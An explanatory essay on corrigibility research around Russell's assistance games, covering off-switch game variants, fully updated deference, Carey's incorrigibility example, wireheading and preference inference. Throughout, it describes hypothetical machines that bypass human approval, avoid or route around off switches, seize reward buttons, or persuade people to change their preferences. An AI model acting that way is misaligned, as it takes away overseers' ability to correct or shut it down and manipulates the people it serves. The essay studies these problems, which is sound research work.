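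Freedman and Gleave restored deference by giving the person a third answer, "wait", which rejects the proposal without switching the robot off. She can say "wait" if she expects any of the robot's other actions to be useful, so if she says "off", the robot can infer that it has nothing better to offer. This works only if she uses the two answers correctly, and Freedman and Gleave expected people to make more mistakes when judging longer plans. The robot could ask about one small step at a time, but then it would interrupt people before it picks up a mug, rinses a plate or touches a cushion. If interruptions count against it, the best robot will sometimes act without asking, though it might still shut down when told to. Freedman and Gleave were not sure whether to count that as deference. They found that their robots tended to fail cautiously, by pausing or looking for more information, and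 were unlikely to take the action that had led the person to say "off".

### When Robbie knows things that Harriet does not

The proof also depends on Harriet knowing everything that matters, but a powerful machine may know much that its users do not. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024), co-written with Russell, gives each side private information and shows that a robot may do best to bypass even a person who never makes a mistake.

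In their example, Harriet wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. Robbie has a piece of code that was written for one of the two versions, and only Robbie knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the payoffs from running the code:

| Harriet's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
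| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If Robbie always asks, Harriet has to answer without knowing which version the code is for. On a version 1.0 system, running the code is worth −1 on average, so she refuses. On a version 2.0 system, it is worth 2 on average, so she agrees. Averaged over the four combinations of code and system, this policy is worth 1. Robbie can raise that to 7/4 by running the code for 1.0 without asking and asking only about the code for 2.0. This policy is better because the code for 1.0 does little harm on a 2.0 system, and Harriet would have refused it on a 1.0 system, where it belongs.

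Whenever Harriet knows everything that Robbie knows, Robbie can always defer without doing worse, as in the original game. Whenever Robbie knows everything that Harriet knows, it never needs to defer. Between these extremes, Garber and colleagues found that giving Harriet more information can make Robbie defer less. In a variant of the example, the system's version can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0, and there are two types of code, A and B. Robbie does best to ask every time if Harriet can see only the first digit of the version number, but to run type A without asking if she can see the full number.

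The reason is that Harriet still does not know which type of code she is judging. If Robbie always asked, Harriet would use the extra digit to refuse on version 1.0 and agree on version 1.1, because those are the better answers on average across both types. Both answers are wrong for type A, which is worth 1 on version 1.0 and −2 on version 1.1. If Robbie runs type A without asking, it still loses 2 on version 1.1 but gains the 1 that Harriet would have refused on version 1.0.

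Enough communication solves the problem. In the file-deletion example, Robbie could tell Harriet which code it has and then defer every time, for an average payoff of 2. But Garber and colleagues showed that when Robbie can send only a limited number of different messages, allowing one more can change the robot from always waiting to hardly ever waiting.

In all these cases, Robbie bypasses Harriet because doing so gives her a higher payoff, so it is not obvious that anything has gone wrong. Garber and colleagues answered that a payoff function may leave out part of what a person cares about, in which case a robot that avoids shutdown to maximise it may be acting against that person's wishes. They left open how often such cases arise in practice.

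A machine can also lose by waiting when other machines are involved. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, ask whether machines that would each defer to humans when alone still do so when they interact. Two rival countries might each have a system that would normally wait for human approval. If each system expects that the other might act first, waiting could give the other side an advantage, and both may act without approval.

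According to a more recent theorem, a machine can defer to people without being uncertain about their preferences. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Nayebi gives a machine five separate objectives in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, having little impact on the world and, last, doing its task. No improvement in the task can make up for a loss in anything above it. Nayebi proves that such a machine defers in the one-round game with private information. He also proves a limit on the probability that it breaks any of the safety rules in longer games, including those in which it creates other machines, even if it has learned each objective slightly wrongly. This design avoids many of the difficulties above, but it gives up Russell's first principle, because satisfying human preferences is no longer the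 machine's only objective.

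## When a machine stops deferring

In the off-switch game, Robbie waits for Harriet because it can learn something from her answer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argued that a machine becomes less uncertain as it learns about people's preferences, and that once it has learned all it can, it has no further reason to defer. He called this the problem of fully updated deference.

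In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander explains the argument with a hypothetical machine that has three equally likely theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, its programmer shouts and lunges for the off switch. The machine rules out blue paperclips, which leaves red paperclips and yellow staples at 50 per cent each.

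Suppose that fully satisfying the true theory is worth 1 and that the other product is worth nothing. Picking one product then has an expected value of 0.5, and making half of each guarantees 0.5. If the machine shuts down, people will pursue what they want without it, so shutting down is better whenever they can achieve more than 0.5. With a thousand theories left, a guess would be worth only 0.001, and the machine would prefer to shut down if people could achieve anything more than that.

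So far, this supports Russell. But the basic off-switch game leaves out an option. The machine can also stay on, find out which theory is true and then act on it. If little is lost in finding out, this is worth nearly 1, which is better than shutting down unless people would do almost as well alone. Uncertainty gives the machine a reason to get information from people, but the machine can often do that without letting them switch it off.

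Eventually the machine will run out of useful evidence. It may still be unsure, giving perhaps a 70 per cent probability to red paperclips and 30 per cent to yellow staples, but if nothing it could observe would change those figures, it will do whatever scores best on the weighted average. That average is a fixed objective, and the machine has the same reason to protect it as any machine in the standard model. It may resist being switched off even earlier if it can foresee that it will one day know enough to pursue its final objective, because being switched off now would prevent it from doing so.

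Yudkowsky considered ways to keep the machine uncertain and thought they all failed. Designers could make it believe that watching people will never settle what the right objective is. But it defers only because it thinks people's behaviour is a good guide to that objective, so watching them will teach it what the objective is. If people's behaviour suits all the remaining theories equally well, it reveals nothing, but the machine could probably find something that suits them all even better. And if the machine's uncertainty has no connection with human behaviour, the machine has no reason to defer. Yudkowsky thought a solution might need a machine that expects its own reasoning about its objective to come out wrong, however much it learns, but he did not know how to specify one.

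### Confident and wrong

Rohin Shah replied that a machine with correct beliefs will know, by the time it has nothing left to learn, that people dislike being killed and like being happy. Acting on that knowledge should turn out well, so nobody will need to correct the machine. On this view, which seems right, fully updated deference is dangerous only when a machine becomes confident of something false.

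*Human Compatible* gives a small example of how that could happen. Robbie might assume that a paperclip has one fixed value to Harriet, when she values it at 80 cents on weekends and 12 cents on weekdays. Robbie updates its beliefs by multiplying the prior probability of each hypothesis by how well that hypothesis predicts the evidence, then rescaling, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays at zero. If Robbie's prior leaves out values that depend on the day, it will never learn what Harriet values, however long it watches her.

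More evidence will still make Robbie more confident. Suppose it gets one indication of a paperclip's value each day and treats the variation as random noise with a standard deviation of 30 cents. After a year, it will estimate the value at about 31 cents, the average over the week, give or take 1.6 cents. If a paperclip costs 20 cents to make, Robbie will be practically certain that Harriet gains about 11 cents from each one. On a Wednesday, she actually loses 8 cents on each. If she then tells Robbie to stop, and Robbie allows for occasional human error, it will conclude that she has made a mistake.

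Robbie can also go wrong when its list of possibilities includes the truth, if it misunderstands what people do. In a comment on his and Rachel Freedman's post about longer off-switch games, Adam Gleave imagined a machine convinced that someone loves vanilla ice cream. When the person asks for chocolate, the machine concludes that they are too embarrassed to admit to such plain tastes. If it were less sure that they loved vanilla, it might accept the request.

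### A switch for when other safeguards fail

In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Ryan Carey built an error into the machine and asked whether people could still control it. In his main example, a person recommends actions to a robot, which then decides for itself. The robot can take a safe action worth 1 to the person or a risky action worth 2 − 52θ. Only the person knows θ, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50.

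In one game in ten, the robot's formula is wrong because a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of a minus sign. The robot then calculates the value of the risky course as 2 + 52θ, which is 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the risky course whatever the person recommends and whatever it learns about θ. In 5 per cent of games, the robot is faulty and θ is 1, so the person loses 50, which lowers the average result by 2.5. The other 95 per cent of games can add at most 1.9, so the person loses on average.

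Carey then put an off switch on the risky course. This made no difference to a robot that treats a shutdown instruction as evidence about θ, because the faulty robot would carry on for either value of θ. Next, he programmed the robot to shut down whenever someone told it to. The person could now recommend the safe course and press the switch if the robot took the risky one. A working robot would score 1 and a faulty one would be switched off and score 0, for an average of 0.9.

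Even this fails if the robot can find a way around the switch. The faulty robot expects to do well on the risky course, so it will take a route where nobody can stop it. Carey tried to remove this incentive by changing the reward for shutting down. With a large bonus, working robots shut down too, and the person gains nothing. He also tried setting the reward equal to what the robot expected from carrying on, an approach called utility indifference. This worked when avoiding the switch slightly reduced the robot's reward, but not when it slightly increased it, as it might if the robot could use the switch's parts for something else.

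Carey chose numbers that make errors very harmful, so the example does not show how often real machines would fail like this. His more general argument does not depend on those numbers. People want an off switch in case the other safeguards fail, and one of those safeguards is the machine's reasoning about what people want. If the switch works only when that reasoning is sound, it will fail when people need it most. This is a strong objection to relying on a machine's uncertainty to make it defer, though the inventors of the off-switch game might not reject it. Gleave wrote that, as far as he knew, they had never believed their model solved the problem under Carey's assumptions.

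A machine could try to detect its own errors. Carey discussed a proposal in which a robot obeys orders for a while and checks how well its model predicts them. If the predictions are poor, it keeps obeying. But suppose its model treats two actions as the same, and the person always chooses the better one. The robot will record perfect predictions, stop taking orders, and may then perform the worse action forever, even if the better action was to shut down.

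Carey wanted a small shutdown module, simple enough for programmers to verify, that would work even if the rest of the system contained serious mistakes. The machine would also need a slight incentive to keep the module. He thought researchers could probably describe such a system as an assistance game, but he did not provide one. In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley states the task without mentioning uncertainty: design a machine that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, does not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Nayebi tries to meet demands of this kind directly, with a design that ranks deference above the machine's task.

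### Russell's replies

Russell answers that a machine should never give zero probability to any preferences people might have. Nobody can list them all in advance, so he suggests letting the set of hypotheses grow. Robbie could start with simple ones, such as a fixed value for paperclips, and add more complicated ones when the simple ones predict Harriet's behaviour badly. As Shah describes it, the process might end with the universal prior, which gives some probability to every pattern a computer program could generate, and more to patterns that need only a short program.

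This would work well for the paperclips. Robbie's estimate would be too high every weekday and too low every weekend, and a hypothesis with two values would soon explain the pattern. It would be harder if no prediction had failed. In another of Russell's examples, a machine's plan to stop climate change would permanently turn the sky orange. People have never had to choose the colour of the sky, so a machine that ignored it could predict their behaviour well and would have no reason to add it to the list. A machine that used the whole universal prior from the start would avoid this, but no computer can calculate that prior exactly.

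Shah thought Russell's approach could work in principle but doubted that it was computationally feasible. He also pointed out that people's preferences change. If Harriet stops wanting paperclips, Robbie's old evidence will mislead it, and even if Robbie can predict the change, it still has to decide whether to serve her present or future preferences. Shah reported that Russell wanted more research on both problems. He added that the error might be in the machine's model of how people behave, which a better prior would not fix. For example, chocolate may already have been on the list used by Gleave's machine. Even so, Shah considered it "quite a strong claim" that nobody could find a reasonable prior.

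Russell and Yudkowsky both responded to Alexander's post. Russell said that MIRI's argument ends with a machine completely certain of a terrible objective, which could happen only if the designers had given every other objective zero probability. He also saw nothing wrong with a machine that stays on just to watch people, as long as this is guaranteed to be harmless. If staying on might do harm, for example because the machine is blocking a railway line, it would have a reason to ask first.

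Yudkowsky answered that the machine does not have to be certain to stop investigating. It will stop when it no longer expects to find evidence worth gathering, and the average of the remaining possibilities may still be far from what people want. He expected that pursuing that average would destroy everything people value, under any learning rule that anyone knows how to write down. He agreed that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves, and that a perfect rule would produce a machine that did what people wanted. But if the programmers had left a line of code out of the rule, the machine would not let them add it later.

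Alexander concluded that they disagreed about whether a machine could end up with a wrong model that people could not correct. Yudkowsky is right that this can happen even if the machine is uncertain, since it stops learning when it runs out of useful evidence, whatever doubts it has left. His prediction that every known learning rule would end in disaster is a much stronger claim, and he did not argue for it in the exchange. His objection is therefore a reason not to rely on uncertainty alone, but it does not show that uncertainty is useless. A commenter on Freedman and Gleave's post described uncertainty as providing a single level of correction. People can change the machine's beliefs about its objective, but not necessarily the rule it uses to learn from them.

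Russell also argued that a prior could leave out the truth and still do little harm. If the machine's final objective were slightly wrong, but pursuing it gave people at least 99.9 per cent of the value they could have had, they would probably still be far better off than without the machine. This is true, but it assumes that a small error in the objective leads to a small loss. An objective could match Harriet's preferences in 999 of every 1,000 choices and still be disastrous if the remaining choice is the one that a powerful machine makes.

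### Losing deference before the learning is over

A machine may also stop deferring long before it has learned everything it can. Sven Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025) gives a version of Russell's hotel example in which Robbie thinks the booking is worth between −10 and 90 to Harriet, and so is 90 per cent sure that she wants the room. Asking her gains so little that Robbie does better by booking without asking if her answer is misleading more than about 1.2 per cent of the time. Her answer might mislead Robbie because she is lying or deceiving herself, or because Robbie mishears her.

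Giving Robbie a chance to hear Harriet's answer would not help. If 2 per cent of answers are misleading, Robbie is willing to listen but will book the room whatever she says. Neth also doubts that designers could program Robbie to ignore the possibility of misleading answers, because a machine with such a poor understanding of people would be bad at many other tasks.

Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the off-switch game. Uncertainty was meant to spare designers from writing down the right objective. If Robbie's prior determines whether it listens to Harriet, they have to get the prior right instead, which Neth presumes is equally hard. That seems too pessimistic, because evidence can improve a poor prior as long as it gives the truth some probability, whereas a machine with a fixed objective will never revise it. But the evidence has to arrive before Robbie acts, so it won't help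 if Robbie is already confident enough to turn the sky orange without asking.

Neth also argues that a machine may not value information at all. The theorem that free information never hurts a decision-maker assumes that the decision-maker maximises expected value and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computation in large problems, so real machines will have to approximate it. If a machine gives any probability to updating badly, then in some situation it will do best to refuse free information. A machine designed to be especially cautious about the worst case may also refuse, because the evidence could mislead it. This argument weakens the guarantee but does not show how often such situations would arise. Neth's argument about misleading answers seems more important in practice.

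Even a person who makes no mistakes may be unable to correct a robot if its starting beliefs favour the wrong goal too strongly. In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026) describe a person and a robot building a shape from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and the person and the robot will each add one. The finished shape will have either both new blocks at the side, or one at the side and one on top. The person wants both at the side, but the robot starts out 70 per cent sure that she wants the other shape.

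She puts her block at the side. The robot assumes that she is acting as though it were not there, so it expects someone who wanted both blocks at the side to make this move every time, and someone who wanted the other shape to make it half the time. The probability of the right shape therefore rises from 0.3 to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.35), or about 0.46. That is still less than half, so the robot puts its block on top. If she had put her block on top, the robot would have been sure that she wanted the wrong shape. Whenever the robot starts out more than two-thirds sure of the wrong shape, nothing she does can stop it from completing that shape.

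Lazarski and Fernández Fisac solve this by having the robot treat her move as a deliberate signal. She could have put a block on top just as easily if she wanted one there, so the robot infers from a block at the side that she wants both at the side. They prove that this method gives the best possible result in games where every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. It can fail if the person is not trying to signal. If she wants one block on top but happens to start at the side, as she would half the time, the robot will put its block at the side too and build the wrong shape. The method also requires her goal to be on the robot's list, so it does not answer Carey.

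### Getting every part right

Alex Turner, who had spent two summers working at Russell's centre, admired *Human Compatible* but thought its proposal depended on too many things going right. In *Thoughts on "Human-Compatible"* (2019), he wrote that designers would have to get "component after component" close enough to correct, including the machine's model of human mistakes and its understanding of what people believe. He accepted that unsolved problems are a poor objection to a research programme, since research is meant to solve them, but he worried about how badly an error in any one part could affect the whole.

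His main example was the problem of telling the machine whose preferences to learn. A machine has a reason to improve its model of the world, because better predictions help it achieve almost anything. But designers have to specify the person before that model exists, without knowing how the finished model will divide up the world. Even if they fix the model's structure in advance, the machine may have a reason to change it to make better predictions, and it could then learn the preferences of something that is not quite Harriet.

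Turner compared this with an approval-directed agent, a design associated with the AI researcher Paul Christiano. The agent, Arthur, estimates how highly a person called Hugh would rate each possible action if he considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Arthur is not trying to bring about any particular future, so it has no reason of its own to acquire money or protect its off switch. Turner expected that poor estimates would make Arthur less useful but almost certainly would not make it work against Hugh.

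Several commenters doubted that the difference was so large. One pointed out that Arthur also needs a model of Hugh and of what it means to consider something at length. Turner replied that Arthur only has to imitate Hugh's ratings, which it could learn from examples, and that his point was about how gracefully the design fails. Another commenter observed that Arthur would have a reason to hide facts Hugh would rather not know, because it values honesty only as far as Hugh approves of it. Others noted that a system trained to predict approval might end up pursuing something else, a problem known as inner alignment.

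If Arthur compares thousands of actions and chooses the one with the highest estimated rating, it is also likely to choose one that it has overrated, and this gets worse the more actions it compares. Turner's contrast still partly holds, because Arthur chooses each action afresh and has no long-term plan to defend. If Hugh tells it to stop, carrying on will probably get a low rating, so Arthur has a reason to obey. But it obeys only if it estimates that rating correctly, so approval does not provide the independent off switch that Carey wanted either.

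## Learning what people want from what they do

To follow Russell's third principle and learn preferences from behaviour, a machine needs a model of how likely a person is to choose each action, given what she wants. It can then work backwards from what she did to what she probably wants.

The simplest model is that people always choose the best option. Russell gave the Future of Life Institute a counterexample. The Go champion Lee Sedol presumably wanted to beat the program AlphaGo, but he couldn't calculate the winning moves. A machine that assumed he was perfectly rational would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. Researchers therefore often assume that people choose noisily, with better options more likely than worse ones:

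probability of an option ∝ exp(β × value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", so the machine works out the right-hand side for every option and divides each result by the total. β measures how reliably the person picks the better option. At zero she chooses at random, and when β is very large she almost always picks the best. (The off-switch game has the same formula with β the other way up, so there a larger β meant more mistakes.)

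Suppose Robbie thinks that either coffee is worth 2 more to Harriet than tea, or tea is worth 1 more than coffee, and gives the first possibility a probability of 0.3. If β is 1, Harriet would pick coffee with probability 0.88 in the first case and 0.27 in the second. When she picks coffee, the probability that she prefers it rises to (0.3 × 0.88)/(0.3 × 0.88 + 0.7 × 0.27), or about 0.58. A second coffee would raise it to 0.82. If Robbie had assumed a β of 3, the first coffee alone would have raised it to 0.90. With a β of 0, it would have stayed at 0.30.

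### Instructions as evidence

Requests need the same kind of interpretation. Russell's late colleague Bob Wilensky built the Unix Consultant, a program that helped people manage their computer files. Someone who asks such a program to make more space on the disk does not want it to delete everything. The philosopher Paul Grice showed how much a request's meaning depends on its context and the speaker's motives. Rohin Shah notes that he would ask for coffee only if he believed somewhere nearby sold it at a reasonable price, so a machine that finds otherwise should check with him.

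Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, applied the same idea to a reward function that a programmer writes down. They treat it as evidence about what she wants, and as good evidence only for the settings she had in mind. Their model is the noisy-choice formula again, with the programmer choosing among reward functions:

probability of writing a reward function ∝ exp(β × true value of the behaviour it produces in the training setting)

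In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that has to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass. She considers only dirt and grass, but the robot later encounters lava. A function that penalised lava and one that rewarded it would have produced the same behaviour on her training map, so the robot learns nothing about lava from the function she wrote and should not trust any value the function assigns to lava.

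Even knowing this, the robot may drive into the lava. Suppose it assigns equal probability to a square of lava being worth −10, 0 or 10, and going round is worth −4. The average value of lava is 0, so a robot that maximises expected value will drive through unless it can ask Alice first. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot sample reward functions that fit the evidence and choose the path with the best worst-case result across them. In this example, the worst case is −10 for driving through and −4 for going round, so the robot goes round.

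Worst-case planning also depends on which option the researchers treat as neutral. If the robot scores one option as zero under every reward function, it will choose that option unless another is better under all of them, so the neutral option becomes the default. In preliminary tests, the average behaviour from the training map worked best as the neutral reference point.

The researchers then compared this robot with one that took Alice's reward function literally, on maps where 5 per cent of the squares were lava. The cautious robot entered the lava less often. In another test, two sensors that had always agreed in training gave different readings for lava, one identifying it as the target and the other as grass. The literal robot could be misled by this, while the cautious one headed for a target that both sensors recognised. The cautious robot also coped with a harder version that had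 no lava detector, where each square produced 50 numbers and Alice's reward function used them directly. All the methods did much worse when a program first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the program sometimes labelled lava as the target.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar will also avoid good things, such as a giant pot of gold. They expected that asking the designer follow-up questions would be key. They also assumed that designers make random errors, but real designers may well repeat the same oversight. They did not test the method with human designers. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) makes the designer's job easier by letting her write a separate reward function for each setting. The robot treats them all as evidence about one underlying objective.

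### What people have already arranged

People rarely mention the things they want a machine to leave alone. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) pointed out that a room where people have been living already reflects many of these preferences. In one example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to tell it not to knock over a vase on the way. The robot can still infer something from the fact that the vase is intact. If someone who didn't care about the vase would have had an even chance of breaking it by now, and someone who cared almost certainly would not have broken it, the intact vase roughly doubles the odds that Alice cares.

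Shah and colleagues' algorithm considers how Alice might have acted before the robot arrived, assuming that she chose her actions with some random error, and looks for the reward function that makes the present state most likely. The robot then acts on a weighted sum of this function and its instructions. They tested the algorithm in small simulated worlds against three alternatives: following the instructions alone, penalising any change to the world, and penalising actions that put some states out of reach.

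In one world, a toy train ran round a track. The robot that penalised change immediately broke the train to keep it where it was. The new algorithm left the train alone, because the train's position did not help explain anything Alice had done. In another world, the robot had no instructions but saw two apples in a basket, inferred that Alice wanted apples picked, and went on picking apples. In a third, the train was running and one of two batteries was missing. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to run, and gave it the other battery before the power ran out. It also inferred that she disliked having batteries, since someone who wanted to get rid of them would act much like someone who wanted to power the train.

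The method failed when the vase was far from any route Alice would have taken. The unbroken vase was then no evidence that she cared about it, so the robot broke it. When the researchers stopped telling the robot where Alice had started, its uncertainty led it to consider routes that would have taken her past the vase, and it avoided breaking it.

These worlds were tiny, and the robot knew in advance how they worked and which features might matter. Shah and colleagues noted that people want oxygen in the atmosphere but did not put it there, so their method would not detect that preference. Russell's example of the orange sky is similar.

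*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) also applies the noisy-choice formula to this method, treating the state of a room as people's choice among all the states they could have left it in. If there is a paved path beside a spotless carpet, people have probably been avoiding the carpet, so the robot should avoid it too.

### The signal and the reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a machine learns from a reward signal, such as a person pressing a button when it does well. If the machine's objective is to maximize that signal, a capable enough machine has a reason to take over the button and press it forever. Researchers call this wireheading, after experiments in which rats pressed a lever to stimulate their own brains.

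Russell proposes to prevent wireheading by separating the reward signal from the actual reward. The actual reward is how well things go for Harriet, and the signal is only evidence about it. Taking over the button would not make things go better for her, and Robbie would lose a source of information. In the hotel example, Harriet's answer was worth an extra 8, which Robbie would lose by forging her approval.

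The argument is sound for a machine that reasons this way, but the machine also needs the right model of where signals come from. If it assumes that a high signal always means Harriet is happy, no matter who pressed the button, it will expect to make her happy by pressing the button itself. Designers also have to build a machine that treats signals as evidence. Standard training may not produce such a machine, because it only adjusts a system towards behaviour that earned high signals. This is a form of the inner alignment problem.

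### Plans, regrets and changing tastes

Russell does not claim that the noisy-choice formula captures how people decide. He told the Future of Life Institute that the biggest departure from rationality is that people choose within layers of earlier commitments. During the interview, for example, he was deciding how to answer a question, not whether to trade stocks on his phone or set fire to the building for the insurance money. A machine that applied the formula to all of these options might conclude that he had little interest in money. It has to work out which options he was considering and which larger plan they belonged to.

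Russell argued that people cannot work out the best possible way to act, because they would have to choose the signals to some 600 muscles that give the best results for the rest of time. People are also short-sighted and weak-willed, and do things in anger that they later regret. A machine therefore has to judge which behaviour reflects what a person wants.

There may sometimes be no single answer to what a person wants. Shah reports that the book raises the possibility of a conflict between a person's experiencing self and remembering self. More data will not settle which of them a machine should serve. Suppose Harriet is miserable for most of a mountain walk, remembers it fondly and books another. A machine that learns from her bookings will favor her remembering self, because that self makes the bookings. One that learns from her face on the way up may favor her experiencing self.

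Preferences also change, and a machine may be able to change them. In a later essay, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell asks how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences will change, and how to avoid giving machines an incentive to make people's preferences easier to satisfy. The second problem resembles wireheading, except that the machine tampers with the person instead of the reward signal. Suppose Harriet wants to play the violin well. Helping her may take years, while persuading her that she would rather watch television might take a week. If Robbie's objective is to satisfy whatever preferences she ends up with, he would do better to persuade her.

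Robbie could instead judge every plan by the preferences Harriet has now. It would then have no reason to talk her out of the violin, but it might try to stop her from ever changing her mind. Shah suggests that a machine might learn people's meta-preferences, their views about which ways of changing their preferences are acceptable. Harriet may be happy for lessons, but not advertising, to change her taste in music. This seems the most promising answer, though her meta-preferences could change too, and the machine would have to infer them from the same imperfect behaviour.

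### Telling preferences from mistakes

All of these difficulties assume that what a person wants can be separated from how badly she pursues it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that this cannot be done from behaviour alone. They model a person as a reward function and a planner that turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. A machine observes only the behaviour, and any reward function can be paired with some planner that would produce exactly that behaviour.

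The noisy-choice formula gives a simple example. If coffee is worth 2 more than tea and β is 1, Harriet picks coffee 88 per cent of the time. She also picks coffee 88 per cent of the time if it is worth 2 less than tea and β is −1, which means she tends to pick the worse option. Watching her for longer won't help, because both explanations give the same probability for every choice she could make. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine already predicts her behaviour perfectly. Even then, without further assumptions, whatever the machine does, some reward function consistent with all its information would make its losses at least half as large as the worst possible.

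The usual remedy is Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the explanation, and found three very simple ones:

- Harriet wants nothing, and just happens to behave as she does.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, and always succeeds.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does, and always fails.

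In any reasonable programming language, none of these is much longer than a bare description of Harriet's behaviour. They would all be useless to Robbie. Under the second, for example, she can never make a mistake, so Robbie would never have a reason to help her do better.

Armstrong and Mindermann also proved that reversing both the planner and the reward function in a sensible explanation gives another of about the same length. This is enough to show that simplicity can't be used to distinguish a person's preferences from their exact opposites. They argued, but did not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer than the three useless ones, because it has to specify every human bias, including why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational. The stronger claim, that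 choosing the simplest explanation leads to the wrong answer, depends on this unproved argument.

Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann concluded that, to infer preferences from behavior, a machine needs "normative assumptions" about what people want or what counts as rational, which it cannot learn from observation. People often agree about each other's preferences and mistakes, so they must already share some of these assumptions.

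When the Future of Life Institute raised this result with Russell in 2019, he used the chess champion Garry Kasparov as an example. It is logically possible that Kasparov wanted to lose every game but reasoned completely backwards, and so kept playing the best move he could find. His delight at winning would have to be backwards too. Russell said this was an old idea in philosophy, which Donald Davidson called radical interpretation, and that interpreting people this way makes the word "preference" meaningless. If someone resigned whenever he had an obvious checkmate, it would make no sense to say that he wanted to win. Russell proposed assuming "minimal rationality", which means that when a choice is obvious, people will generally make it. Under this assumption, someone who keeps choosing a $1,000 bill over a lump of coal prefers the money.

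Russell thought that he and Armstrong differed mainly in emphasis, which seems right. Minimal rationality is a normative assumption, so Russell accepts the theorem but denies that it matters much in practice. The assumption rules out the reversed Kasparov, but not the explanation that Kasparov wanted to play exactly the moves he played, blunders included, because someone with those wishes makes the obvious choice every time. To rule that out, a machine must also assume that he cared more about results than about particular moves. Minimal rationality is also least reliable where weakness of will is strongest, as with a smoker who wants to quit but often smokes anyway, even though the choice is obvious.

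### When the model of people is slightly wrong

A machine with the right kind of assumptions may still get the details wrong. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) found that very mild errors in the model of how people choose can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward function. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), they worked out exactly when a person's departures from each standard model, including the noisy-choice model, lead to faulty conclusions.

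The apple-picking robot shows how such an error can arise. Its algorithm had to assume how long Alice had been acting before the robot arrived. When Shah and colleagues set this to 100 steps, far more than she had taken, the algorithm inferred that she could not have wanted apples much, because she had picked only two in all that time. The overestimate did not harm its conclusions about what to avoid, because a vase that has survived for longer is stronger evidence that Alice cares about it.

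One remedy is to study people in tasks where researchers already know what those people want. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) describes work that uses such tasks to estimate either β or people's beliefs about how the world works. Another project measured drivers' skill by assuming that they did not want to hit obstacles, which is a very plausible normative assumption of the kind Armstrong and Mindermann asked for. But a value of β estimated from driving may not apply to choosing a career, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

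The technique can still be useful. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) quotes an assessment that the technique has had great success in predicting how vehicles will move and in guiding self-driving cars through unfamiliar surroundings. But a machine can predict behaviour well without having found the true reward function.

Most of these methods also assume that people already know how to get what they want. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) dropped that assumption in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, which Russell co-wrote. Their example is someone who tries several kinds of film before discovering that she likes thrillers best. They first considered a person whose average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero as she learns. An observer can predict her best option well just by assuming it is whatever she chose last. But they proved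 that no method is guaranteed to reveal how much she values each option, however long the observer watches.

They got a better result for people who still choose noisily after they have learned what they like. If Harriet always orders coffee, Robbie can't tell whether she finds tea nearly as good or disgusting. If she orders coffee 88 per cent of the time and tea 12 per cent, and β is 1, Robbie can calculate that coffee is worth about 2 more to her. Her lapses are informative only if Robbie knows β. With a β of 2, the same orders would mean a difference of 1. Robbie needs the right figure to decide how far to go for coffee when there is tea in the cupboard.

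## Whose preferences count

A machine that knew exactly what everyone wanted would still have to decide whose wishes to serve. Russell's first principle, that the machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, is therefore an ethical claim as well as a design rule. It gives no weight to the machine's own interests, and animals matter only as far as people care about them.

Russell explains what he means by a preference with a thought experiment in which a person watches films of two lives she might lead, each detailed enough to feel like living it, and says which she prefers or that she has no preference. Preferences in this sense include moral convictions as well as tastes in pizza toppings. If it upsets someone that other people break a moral rule, a machine has to count that too, though not without limit.

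Robbie has no preferences of its own. It might protect itself to spare Harriet the cost of repairs, but Russell thinks any built-in preference for its own survival would give it an incentive that is not strictly aligned with human well-being.

People often ask Russell whose values he plans to put into the machine, and what gives a well-off, white, male Western scientist the right to choose. He answers that he does not want to put in anyone's. The machine would learn a separate model of each person's preferences, about eight billion in all. A robot in a vegetarian household would learn not to cook meat for its owner, but would cook it for the neighbours with the owner's permission. It would not copy bad behaviour. If it saw an official taking bribes to pay for his children's education, it would learn that he badly wants them educated and look for ways to help that did not hurt others.

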